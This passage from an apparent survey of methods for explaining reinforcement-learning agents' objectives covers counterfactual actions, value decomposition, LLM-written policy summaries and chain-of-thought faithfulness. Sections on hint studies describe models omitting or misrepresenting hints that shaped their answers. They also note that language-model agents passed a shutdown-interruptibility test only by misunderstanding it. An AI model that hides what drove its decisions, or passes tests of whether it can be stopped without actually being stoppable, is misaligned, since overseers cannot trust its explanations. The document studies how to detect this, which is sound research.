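Link scores from the first method can show how a known objective leads to a series of actions, but they can't confirm that the agent has that objective. The planner needs a reward to plan again, so whoever calculates the score has to supply the agent's objective or infer it. Suppose an engineer applied the method to the CoinRun agent using the reward in its training code. Without the coin, going right would earn the planner no reward, so the scores would link each step right to the coin. But the actual agent ran to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there.

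A network trained by reinforcement learning usually has no planner that can be rerun with a later action barred. The nearest equivalent is to train another agent in mazes where the door never opens, but that agent may learn a different objective, and each barred action would require another round of training.

### Forcing a different action now

Forbidding the present action takes much less computation. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) keep the policy fixed, forbid the action the agent chose at one point in a run so that it must take another, and then let it continue as usual. They repeat this at every state in the run and compare the rewards and lengths of the resulting runs with those of the original.

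To choose which run to explain, they first score each state by what is at stake there:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

At the junction this is 5.561 for the door agent and 0.8 for the key agent. In front of the door, where the worst mistake is to step back and return, the door agent can lose only 10 − 8.1 = 1.9. A state is therefore important when a mistake there would lose a lot of reward that the agent could not easily recover, and it need not be the state where the agent earns its reward.

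Clifford and colleagues multiply this score by a second term and average the result over the run. Of the terms they tried, |V(s)/V(s_final)| worked best. It is the value of the state relative to that of the final state, which they treat as closeness to the goal. They tested the ranking on runs collected throughout training, which included both good and bad ones. In Lunar Lander, the five highest-ranked runs had an average reward of 207 and lasted 319 steps. Without the extra term, the top five had an average reward of 117 and all ran to the limit of 1,000 steps. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed arm up to a target height, the difference was slight (68.8 steps with the term and 70.0 without it).

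They then forced alternatives along the top run in each environment. Every alternative did worse, taking longer in Acrobot and earning less in Lunar Lander, while the run chosen without the extra term had some better alternatives. This success is partly due to selection, because the method takes the run with the best outcome from the top of the ranking, and a very good run is hard to improve. Most people would want a fully trained agent explained, but the method is less useful there, as Clifford and colleagues acknowledge, because nearly all of such an agent's runs are equally good.

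At the junction, forcing either agent west lowers its return to 1. This justifies going east, but it doesn't identify the later action that made the step worthwhile. Forbidding the agent to open the door once it gets there doesn't identify that action either, because the agent has already gone east. This test can show only how the agent recovers.

Amitai, Septon and Amir show users a similar comparison in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023). At each state the agent reaches, their method generates an alternative path of k steps and shows it beside the one the agent took. It can also rank these pairs by the last states they reach. The comparison covers only k steps, so at the junction a k of 4 would end it one step before the door opens.

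### Splitting the value by source

Methods that don't bar any action can still uncover later rewards if they break up the agent's value estimate. TalkToAgent did this by running a simulator forward. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, had trained agents to learn the parts directly. The environment returns a separate reward for each type c, such as fuel or a safe landing, and the agent learns a value Q_c for each. As in TalkToAgent, these values add up to the action value. The differences

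$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

are the reasons for and against choosing a₁ over a₂. For east over west, the door agent has +6.561 from the door and −1 from the coin, while the key agent has +1.8 from the key and −1 from the coin. When there are many types, a shorter explanation gives the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, along with the disadvantages that make every member of that set necessary.

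These parts are accurate only if the agent learns them in the right way. In an earlier algorithm called HRA (Hybrid Reward Architecture), each part assumed that the agent's next action would be the best one for that part alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the action a⁺ with the highest total value in the next state, and move every part towards

$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^+)$$

They prove that, when the agent stores its values in a table, this converges to the correct value for each type. In a small grid world whose correct values could be calculated exactly, a neural-network version also came close, but HRA did not. When the HRA agent reached the square below a treasure, it pushed against a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode at once, and the part for gold assumed that the agent could still go back for some gold. The separate parts revealed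 this mistake, which would not have been visible in the total value.

This method needs a reward that divides into meaningful types and an agent trained on those types from the start. The reasons it produces also depend on which events the reward is assigned to. Under the shaped reward, the same step east gets +8.1 from the key, −1.539 from carrying it, and nothing from the door. A reader of those figures would think the agent cared about keys, although the step's link to opening the door is as strong as before.

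### Splitting the value by time

A value of 6.561 from the door doesn't show when the door will open. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, train a network to predict each of the next N rewards separately, with one last entry for everything after them:

$$q(s,a) = \Big(\mathbb{E}[R_t],\; \mathbb{E}[\gamma R_{t+1}],\; \dots,\; \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N-1}R_{t+N-1}],\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty}\gamma^i R_{t+i}\Big]\Big)$$

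The expectations are for taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The entries add up to the ordinary action value, but the total does not determine them. With N = 5, the entries for going east would be (0, 0, 0, 0, 6.561, 0) for the door agent and (0, 1.8, 0, 0, 0, 0) for the key agent.

In one example, a drone chooses between four coins worth 1 each and a chest worth 4 at the end of another path. With a discount factor of 0.95, the coins are worth 3.52 and the chest 3.26. The full vectors show that the two paths have equal total rewards before discounting and that the drone prefers the coins because they come sooner.

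Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents to produce the longer output while imitating the original agents. The retrained agents scored about as well as the originals in the three games tested (399 compared with 387 in Breakout, for example). Each training run took around seven hours on one graphics processor.

In Space Invaders, one agent predicted a reward every 8 or 9 steps. It predicted the next two confidently, but its predictions for later ones were spread over several steps. In Breakout, a saliency map for the next reward highlighted the ball, while a map for the reward 40 steps away put more weight on the bricks. In Seaquest, firing brought a reward sooner than waiting did, but the predictions for the two actions then converged, so the choice affected only when the reward would come.

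These agents choose the action with the largest total predicted reward, so the predictions help determine the action. That makes them better evidence than the CoinRun agent's value estimates, which came from a part of the network that wasn't used to choose its actions. But the predictions don't show what the agent expects to do to earn the reward.

Their horizon is also shorter than it looks. The agents use a discount factor of 0.99, so the first 40 steps carry only about a third of the return's total weight (1 − 0.99^40 = 0.33), and a single entry covers the rest. Grouping several steps into each entry extends the horizon but makes the timing less precise. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits the value by both time and type of reward, and can predict events as well as rewards. At the junction, such a prediction would include both the door and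 the fifth action.

### Intermediate goals

A user may find it easier to understand where an agent is heading than a list of expected rewards. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, look for what they call strategic states, which serve as intermediate goals. Their method calculates the most likely path between every pair of states under the agent's policy and uses these paths to group states. For each state s in a group Φ, it then counts the paths out of the group that pass through s:

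$$C(s,\Phi) = \sum_{\substack{s'\in\Phi \\ s'\neq s}}\; \sum_{s''\notin\Phi} \mathbf{1}\big[s \in T(s',s'')\big]$$

T(s′, s″) is the set of states on the most likely path from s′ to s″, and the bracket equals 1 if s is in that set. The strategic states are those with high counts that are far apart from one another.

In a maze of four rooms, the groups matched the rooms almost exactly and the strategic states were the doorways. In a task with a locked door, the method picked out states in which the agent faced the key and then held it. When the door was closed but unlocked, the method picked out states in which the agent faced the door and went through it.

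The method doesn't need the agent's reward or value estimates, but it does need a simulator to run the policy in. In large environments it considers only states within six to eight steps of the starting point, so it can't find goals further away. A high count shows only that the agent's paths tend to go through a state, not that the state is a goal. For example, every path to the key goes through the eastern passage, so the agent will go through it whether its goal is the key or the door.

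Luss and colleagues tested whether people could infer an agent's objective from these states. They trained one agent to eat food in a small version of Pac-Man and another to hunt the ghost. Participants saw explanations of each agent and labeled its objective "eat", "hunt" or "unclear". The researchers received 37 responses and removed 5 that were probably duplicates. Participants identified the objective significantly more often from strategic states than from the rules of a decision tree (p = 0.01). They marked fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations unclear, compared with more than 25% of the decision-tree explanations.

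This is direct evidence that people can recognise an objective from the states an agent heads for, at least when they know the two candidates in advance. But no participants saw ordinary boards from the same games, so the study doesn't show how much the selection of states contributed. Some of the benefit may also have come from the format, because the strategic-state explanations showed whole game states, while the boards in the decision-tree explanations marked the possible positions that fitted a rule.

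Frost, Watkins and colleagues got a much weaker result in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022). They showed people how an agent continued from states like those it would meet in use, then asked them to pick its behaviour from several options. People were right 36.38% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Their accuracy was still significantly higher than with runs from random states or from states where the choice of action mattered most, which seemed to mislead people.

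## Language summaries of a whole policy

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) presents SySLLM (Synthesized Summary using Large Language Models), a system in which a language model reads a written record of many episodes and writes a short description of how the agent behaves. The description covers the whole policy, so it can include habits that a prompt about one state and one action leaves out.

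### From episodes to a paragraph

Hand-written rules first turn each observation into a sentence, such as "The agent is facing a locked door with a key to the left", and each action into a phrase, such as "move forward". The record stores these captions in order, along with the reward so far and the episode number.

The captions describe only objects and their positions relative to the agent, so if the agent had learned to react to the shade of a wall, the summary couldn't include that. Caption words like "key" and "lava" also bring associations that the agent may not have.

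The prompt combines the record with instructions and a description of the environment, including its objective. In Unlock, a locked-door task, the stated goal is to maximise reward by opening the door. The instructions include describing recurring patterns, measures of efficiency, and the agent's field of vision.

If the record D is longer than the κ tokens (pieces of text) that the model can take in, the program splits it into parts D₁ to D_M, summarises each, and then summarises the summaries:

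$$T(D)=\begin{cases} S(D) & \text{if } |D|\le\kappa\\ T\big(\{T(D_1),\dots,T(D_M)\}\big) & \text{if } |D|>\kappa\end{cases}$$

Here S(D) is a summary that the model writes in one go. To get it, the model writes K candidates, and an embedding model turns each candidate T_i into a vector φ(T_i), so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The program averages the vectors and measures each candidate's distance from the average:

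$$c=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\varphi(T_i), \qquad d_i=\lVert\varphi(T_i)-c\rVert$$

It then ranks the candidates by their distance from the average and keeps the one in the middle of the ranking, such as the fifth closest of ten. Admoni and colleagues reason that candidates near the average cover broad patterns and those further away contain more specific details, so the middle one should balance the two.

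This step never compares a candidate with the record. If nine of the ten candidates share a wrong assumption about the agent, the program will probably keep one of the nine.

Splitting the record can also lose the connection between distant steps. Suppose a maze has a red key and a blue key, and the agent always takes the one that fits a door it will reach much later. If the split falls between the key and the door, the language model has to summarise the first part before seeing anything that shows the colour matters. It may write "the agent takes a key and heads east", and the final summary then cannot include the strategy of matching keys to doors, although the full record did.

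Models with longer context windows need the record split into fewer parts. The researchers had to split it for Crafter, a two-dimensional world inspired by Minecraft, where the trained agent's episodes averaged 235 steps. They did not compare summaries of split records with summaries of whole ones.

### What the experts compared

Admoni and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to summarise nine agents. Seven played in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which an agent sees only the squares near it. Three of these played Unlock: a goal-directed agent that saw a 7 × 7 area, a short-sighted agent that saw 3 × 3, and one that acted at random. The other four each played in a different world, with moving obstacles, a gap in a strip of lava, a red and a blue door, or walls to get around. The remaining two agents played Crafter, where one had learned to collect resources and the other acted at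 random. The record contained 50 episodes for each MiniGrid agent and five for each Crafter agent.

Six graduate students experienced in reinforcement learning watched a 120-second video of each agent assigned to them and wrote their own summaries, following the same guidelines as the language model. The researchers divided all the summaries into individual claims. Recall is the share of an expert's claims that SySLLM also made. Precision is the share of SySLLM's claims that the expert also made, or accepted when asked. A partial match counts as half.

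| Agent | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock, goal-directed | 0.687 | 0.864 |
| Unlock, short-sighted | 0.878 | 0.839 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Lava Gap | 0.794 | 0.811 |
| Red-Blue Doors | 0.871 | 0.834 |
| Crossing | 0.914 | 0.795 |
| Crafter, resource collector | 0.931 | 0.871 |
| Crafter, random | 0.902 | 0.929 |
| Mean | 0.840 | 0.839 |

The table has no scores for the random agent in Unlock. Admoni and colleagues describe both measures as consistently above 0.8, which is true of the means but not of every agent. Results also differed between experts, and for the goal-directed agent in Unlock, the summary covered half of one expert's points and 92% of another's.

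High scores mean that the language model and the experts, who watched a video of the agent, reached similar conclusions. The experts had no access to the agent's network, so they could make the same mistake as the model, which would raise the scores.

The random agent in Crafter, which picks each action with equal probability, shows how this can happen. The six points that Admoni and colleagues print from its summary include a poor survival strategy, a lack of combat, attempts to craft without understanding what crafting requires, and "predictable behavior". None mentions chance. The agent did fail at these things, but the summary presents the failures as bad attempts to reach goals it never had. The experts gave this summary the highest precision of all.

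SySLLM described the random agent in Unlock better, as unstructured and prone to needless repetition. This counts in SySLLM's favour because the prompt included a goal that the model could have attributed to the agent.

The researchers also compared claims with performance statistics, but these often don't measure what the claim describes. For example, they matched the claim that the Lava Gap agent consistently "jumps" the gap with its success rate of 100%. The success rate shows only that the agent got past the lava, and it must have walked, because MiniGrid agents can't jump.

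### What readers preferred and what they could identify

Admoni and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and analysed responses from 192 of them. They compared SySLLM's text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an established method that shows clips of an agent in varied states where the choice of action matters most. Participants watched a longer video of one of the trained Unlock agents and then judged both kinds of summary. Of the participants, 75.5% preferred the text, and the average strength of preference was 5.97 on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral.

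Some participants liked the text because it gave reasons. One had noticed the agent turning at seemingly random corners and was pleased that the summary explained why. But a video of the agent's movements can't show whether that reason is right.

In the second task, participants read the text or watched the clips and tried to pick out the same agent from three 20-second videos. Both groups did better than guessing:

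| Agent | Correct answers, text compared with clips | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | No significant difference (p = 0.31) | No significant difference |
| Random | No significant difference (p = 0.41) | No significant difference |
| Short-sighted | No significant difference (p = 0.39) | Higher with text (p = 0.0008) |

A study of this size could miss a modest difference between text and clips, so these results don't prove that the two work equally well. For the short-sighted agent, the text made people more confident but not detectably more accurate.

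The task also required little knowledge of objectives. Both trained agents had learned to open the door, and the third moved at random, so participants could tell them apart by how they moved and how well.

### Regularities, goals and causes

A summary can mix several kinds of claim in one sentence. In Red-Blue Doors, where the agent has to open the red door first, one summary includes this sentence: "The agent prioritizes opening the red door before the blue door, optimizing reward accumulation." The first part describes a regularity, which readers can check by counting how often the red door opened first. The second part describes a goal that fits the task, but the same record would fit an agent that had only learned to approach red doors and would do so even if the reward required the opposite order.

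The summary of the short-sighted agent includes the causal claim that "Decisions are heavily influenced by its immediate field of vision". This is plausible, because the researchers had restricted its view to nine squares. However, the full summary of the goal-directed agent in their supplement includes almost the same claim, although that agent had a much wider view. The researchers' prompt included a question about the field of vision and its influence on decisions, so the model was likely to mention it in either case. A researcher could test the claim by moving a key just outside the agent's view and checking whether its action changes.

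The supplement's summary also gives the goal-directed agent's main goal as finding a key and using it to open a door, which is very close to the goal in the prompt. Testing whether SySLLM can recover an objective would require an agent whose known objective differs from the one in the prompt, such as the key agent with its record described as a door-opening task. None of the nine agents provided this test.

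Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, acknowledges the wider problem that more abstract and fluent explanations are harder to check against the agent's behaviour. One remedy is to make the language model cite its evidence. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also summarises runs in layers, but its prompt for a batch of runs requires short quotations, each with the identifier of the run it comes from. Another prompt is then used to generate hypotheses about how runs with high and low reward differ. A reader can use a citation to confirm that an event happened, but not why it happened.

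*ATLAS* (2026) replaces most of the prose with a finite-state model, a diagram of situations and the actions that lead from one to another. The method simplifies recorded runs and uses an algorithm to infer a diagram that fits them. In a case study, it produced short explanations of a language-model agent that looked for security weaknesses in 12 vulnerable machines. The diagram keeps the order of events, and an engineer can test it on new runs. But if the door agent and the key agent took the same steps in every recorded run, the method would still produce the same diagram for both.

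### Looking for a hidden objective

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* comes closest to testing what a language model can infer without being told the task. In one experiment, the model received only sequences of actions and observations, without object names or rewards. It worked out the structure of the environments, including that the agent could see only part of them, but had trouble identifying the purpose of the things in them. In one grid world, it confused the agent with the goal in most runs. In another, it mistook the agent's marker for a fixed object, either a door or a goal.

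In a world with lava, the model described the lava as an "unclear entity" and never identified it as a hazard. SySLLM's summary of the Lava Gap agent describes the agent as having "awareness of environmental hazards", but SySLLM was given captions that used the word "lava", as well as a description of the task and a record of the rewards. The experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the view that much of what SySLLM writes about the agent's purpose comes from the prompt.

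Other recent work on hidden objectives reconstructs a reward instead of writing a description. *IR³* (2026) infers a reward from a language model's outputs, trains a new policy on it, and measures how far the new policy is from the original. The distance was 0.024, compared with 0.0458 for the untrained baseline. A competing method got closer, at 0.018, without learning an explicit reward, so a close match alone doesn't show that the inferred reward is the right one.

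*The Alignment Auditor* keeps a probability distribution over possible objectives and narrows it as evidence arrives. It also flags prompts for which the inferred objective is unreliable. SySLLM instead reduces several candidate summaries to one. If six candidates described an agent as heading for doors and four as collecting keys, the user would see only one of these descriptions. Showing the split would let the user know that the record might fit both, although the split wouldn't be a proper probability.

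Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, stating that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents. They studied a language-model agent that navigates a grid, combining tests of its behaviour with an analysis of its activations. The activations encoded a rough map with approximate positions for the agent and its goal, and the agent's actions were broadly consistent with that map. A summary written from captions cannot include evidence from the agent's activations.

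### Describing a strategy by its landmarks

An earlier design gave the language model much less to interpret. In *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023) explained to people how a robot partner planned to share a task. In their maze, a person and a robot must each carry a jewel to an exit, and each jewel lies behind a door that stays open only while the other player stands on a button. The players can do this in several orders, but both must follow the same one.

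The method groups recorded runs by strategy, then looks for landmarks, states that every run in a group passes through. The researchers wrote out the rules and landmarks in words and asked ChatGPT to describe, in fewer than 15 words, what happened between each landmark and the next. A typical answer is that one player walks up to a button while the other collects the upper jewel. The prompt includes both landmarks, which leaves the model little opportunity to invent a motive.

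To choose the first landmark, Pandya and colleagues looked for states where the strategies call for different actions. If there are k strategies z₁ to z_k, a state s qualifies when

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i,j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s,z_i)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\mid s,z_j)\big) > t$$

where D_KL measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ and t is a threshold. Most of these states came just before the players committed to a strategy. If the door agent and the key agent were two such strategies, the junction would score 0 because both always go east. Their first difference could come only after they have the key, so that is where an explanation would have to look for it.

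The landmarks describe the robot's behaviour accurately partly because the researchers designed the robot to follow them. In a pilot study, a learned policy completed one of the strategies with only 25% of participants, so the researchers replaced it with a planner that heads for each landmark in turn. For an ordinary trained network, the landmarks would describe where it tends to go, but they might not guide its choices.

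The main study had 49 participants, but technical errors reduced the sample to 43. In the maze, people who saw landmarks as images or in a video finished their first game significantly faster than people who got no explanation. Videos of a whole run without landmarks brought no significant improvement. People also followed the robot's suggested strategy more often after seeing landmark images than after seeing plain videos. In a simpler task, where a person and two robots only had to avoid each other, all the explanations shortened the first game.

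The landmark explanations included text and the plain videos didn't, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the language and how much from the choice of states. The groups were also small, with 7 to 14 people in each. When participants later met a new partner that picked a strategy at random, the earlier explanations made no significant difference, perhaps because everyone had practised by then.

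Agents that act without a central controller are harder to summarise because the order of events is less certain. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng address this by summarising the order of tasks and which agents cooperate. Users can also ask "when", "why not" and "what" questions about particular agents.

### When a pattern is enough

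Observing many episodes can distinguish between strategies that are both consistent with a single step. Suppose the search-and-rescue engineer from earlier walks past rubble 90% of the time under Search but only 10% under Rescue. If the occasions are independent, the odds in favour of Search are multiplied by 9 each time it walks past. A reader who starts at 9 to 1 in favour of Rescue should be undecided after one such occasion and favour Search by 81 to 1 after three.

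More episodes in the same maze can't distinguish the door agent from the key agent, because both take the same steps there. SySLLM collects its episodes from the agent's usual environment, but an engineer could add episodes from altered environments, such as CoinRun levels with the coin in random places. A summary could then report that the agent ran past the coins.

Some users may need only a reliable forecast of what an agent will do. A person sharing the maze with a robot has to know which button it will go to, and a correct description of its habits is enough for that. Participants in the SySLLM study matched summaries to videos but never predicted an agent's next move. Yang and colleagues rewarded explanations that helped a reader infer an agent's action, and researchers could test whether a policy summary does the same for episodes that weren't used to write it.

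A forecast based on an agent's habits becomes less reliable when the situation changes. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives an example from Safe Interruptibility, a grid world that tests whether an agent lets its operators stop it. Language-model agents scored well on the hidden measure of safety, but closer inspection showed that they had misunderstood the environment. "The agent does not prevent interruptions" would be an accurate summary of their recorded behaviour. But an operator who took that summary as a sign that the agent was willing to be stopped could wrongly expect the same behaviour from an agent that understood how to prevent interruptions.

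## Agents that give their own reasons in language

An agent that is itself a language model doesn't need a separate explainer. At the junction, it would read a description of the maze, write reasoning such as "The coin is worth 1, but the key opens a door worth 10", and then write its move. Reinforcement learning trains this agent like any other, by making text that led to reward more likely. The state is everything the model has read and written so far, and the action is whatever it writes next.

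Reasoning that comes before an action is part of the state in which the model chooses that action. If s is the description, r the reasoning and a the move, then

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_r \pi(r \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid s, r)$$

The last term contains r, so different reasoning can lead to a different move. It also contains s, so the move can depend on something in the description that the reasoning omits. For example, if the description includes a note that most earlier players went east, the model could go east because of the note but write only about the door.

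An explanation that a user requests after the move can't have influenced it. The model writes the explanation from the description, the move and perhaps its earlier reasoning, which is much the same information that a separate explainer would get. The model's one possible advantage over a separate explainer is that its own weights produced the move.

Researchers can test whether reasoning affects an answer by editing the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes how Lanham and colleagues shortened and paraphrased the reasoning of Claude models and inserted mistakes into it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. At the junction, an engineer could change "opens a door worth 10" to "opens nothing" and see whether the model now goes west. If it does, that sentence affected the choice, but the note about earlier players may have affected it too.

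### How often models mention a hint

Researchers find out what a model's reasoning omits by adding a factor whose influence they can measure. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, then looked at the cases in which the hint had influenced the answer. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it. In a further experiment, reinforcement learning made models use hints more often to get reward, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Training can therefore make a model rely more on a factor that its reasoning rarely mentions.

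Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), the newest from around the start of 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that favoured a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that wrong answer, which happened in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with hints. The score is the share of those 10,276 runs in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

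Scores ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were almost unrelated to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, far above the earlier 39%. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The score therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

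The results for five of the hints also depended on Young's scoring method. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other first searched for telltale phrases, such as a reference to the professor, and sent only the remaining cases to three other language models.

| Hint | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
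| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor's opinion suggests that models nearly always mentioned the professor but often misrepresented the opinion's role by presenting the answer as their own conclusion.

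Young also searched for the phrases separately in the reasoning and in the final answer that a user would read. The phrases appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but their instructions were to select exactly one answer, so some final answers may have been too short to include any reasons.

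Whether a model acknowledges an influence also depends on the kind of influence. In a study that Young cites, Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that pattern held for agents, their explanations of successful actions could be among the least complete.

These tests count only cases in which the hint changed the answer. A model that mentioned every hint would score 100%, even though the hints made no measured difference in 71% of Young's runs. A small change to a prompt can also alter the answer to a hard question by chance. If the new answer happens to match the hint, the model loses credit for not mentioning the hint, even though it may have played no part.

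### Training models to disclose influences

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a word or phrase into a question and compared the model's decisions with and without it. They penalised explanations that left out an insertion that changed the decision, or mentioned one that did not. One question asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If the model answers that Jordan wanted to help, but changes its answer to "to take credit" when the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, a faithful explanation should mention "secretly".

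Let I be 1 if the insertion changed the decision and M be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion. The reward is 1 when I and M agree and 0 otherwise. The insertion changes the decision in half of the dataset's examples, and the final score is the correlation between I and M over the whole dataset. If the explanations always or never mention the insertion, the score is 0. If half of them mention it, a score of φ means that I and M agree in (1 + φ)/2 of the examples.

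Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For inserted random words, the correlations reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. For a user's hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", they reached 0.664 and 0.607. A correlation of 0.664 corresponds to being right about 83% of the time, compared with about 50% before training. But the results section gives the same two figures for another kind of training, in which the models only answered yes or no to whether an insertion had changed their decision, so one pair may be a mistake.

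The models trained to answer yes or no became much better at detecting influential insertions, but when asked for an explanation, they didn't disclose the influence and often wrote that the inserted word had no effect. Rewarding the explanations themselves taught the models to disclose the influence, and this carried over to questions from other datasets.

Training on one kind of influence carried over poorly to other kinds. Llama trained on random words scored 0.178 on users' hints, which means it was right about 59% of the time. Training on users' hints didn't produce a similar gain on random words, and the effect didn't appear in Qwen. Cheah and colleagues consider the 0.178 suggestive evidence that Llama learned a general rule about disclosure. A result from one model in one direction of transfer is thin support for that, and they acknowledge that they can't explain why the models differ.

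Before training, Cheah and colleagues also labelled which insertions were influential, and they didn't update those labels as the model changed. A word that once altered the model's decision might have stopped doing so. They warn that some of the improvement may come from the model's decisions shifting to fit the old labels.

During training, Llama wrote each explanation in a new context that contained the question and its decision. This is a state-to-action explanation, except that the agent and the explainer share weights. Llama may have learned to recognise how its own decisions depend on the wording, or only which kinds of words usually change an answer. A researcher could check by training a different model on the same examples. If that model explained Llama's decisions equally well, Llama's success wouldn't require special access to its own decision-making.

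Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used feature attribution to write the training examples. If a model classifies the text x as ŷ, the score of a word w is how much the probability of ŷ falls when a blank replaces the word:

$$I(w \mid x) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w})$$

The word with the highest score becomes the target answer. The researchers trained Tulu 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to name this word, rewrite the text with the word blanked out, or replace it so that the prediction changes. They count an explanation as faithful if the corresponding edit changes the model's prediction.

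When the 7B model judged whether social media posts were positive or negative, the share of faithful one-word explanations rose from 12.0% to 30.0% after training. Many posts have no single word whose removal would change the prediction, so no one-word explanation of them could pass the test. With only two labels, if removing any single word would change the prediction, removing the highest-scoring word will. Removing that word changed the prediction in 34.2% of the training examples, so the trained model came close to the highest possible score, provided that the new posts were similar and training left its classifications largely unchanged. In the other posts, several words may support the same prediction, so removing only one of them doesn't change it.

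Faithfulness improved in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style, and fell in the other three. The gains carried over to new tasks mainly when the models named a word. After training on social media posts, the 13B model improved by 7.2 percentage points at explaining whether one sentence follows from another, and by 4.4 points at explaining news topics. Training in one style also helped in others, as models that had learned only to name an important word got better at blanking out words and rewriting the text. Doi and colleagues think this suggests a broader ability, though they tested it mostly on changes to single words, and Tulu 2 is an old model.

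Admoni measures faithfulness by comparing the features that influenced a model's decision with those that influenced the text of its explanation. She reports that agreement between the two was largely unrelated to task accuracy, and that training the model to prefer explanations with closer agreement increased agreement without reducing accuracy. A more capable agent therefore won't necessarily give more faithful explanations unless someone trains it to.

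### From one answer to a long task

Each of these tests changes something in the prompt and looks at a single decision. A model that passed them might disclose the note about earlier players at the junction, but that wouldn't show whether its goal was the key or the door.

The same design could test reasoning about a later outcome. An engineer would remove the door, check whether the agent's first move changes, and compare the result with the agent's original reasoning. The agent would fail if it had mentioned the door but still went east after the door was removed, or if it had not mentioned the door but went west instead.

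Arghal and colleagues ran the behavioural half of such a test on their language-model agent. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent collected the key and reached its goal in every run. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 of 100 runs. Some of these pick-ups may have been accidental, because the agent collects a key automatically whenever it enters the key's square. But when it could choose between two paths, it favoured the one with the key and picked the key up 67.3% of the time. If the agent had written "I need the key to reach the goal" in a maze without a door, that reason might have fitted its actions but would have been wrong about the maze.

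An agent's stated plan can cover many steps, so researchers can compare it with what the agent does later. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models each write a plan and then carry it out one step at a time. A program checked whether each agent completed all the scorable steps in its plan in the stated order, allowing extra actions in between.

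The agents kept to the order in 21.5% to 27.4% of runs in simulated household tasks, 12.1% to 25.4% in software repairs, 28.2% to 44.6% in one test of web navigation, and 42.2% to 67.9% in another. Longer plans usually fared worse. In the first web test, Qwen3.6 kept to 31.5% of plans with four or five steps but only 8.6% of those with eight to ten. This could happen even if the steps in long plans were just as reliable as those in short ones. If every step has an 80% chance of going as planned, an agent will complete 33% of five-step plans and 11% of ten-step plans.

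Abandoning a plan can also be sensible. An agent that planned to fetch a key should skip that step if it finds the door open, and doing so doesn't change its objective. Agents with different objectives can also follow the same plan. The door agent and the key agent could both announce "go east, then pick up the key" and then do it. Oota and colleagues measure how well a plan predicts the order of an agent's actions, but they don't test whether the agent pursues the objective it states.

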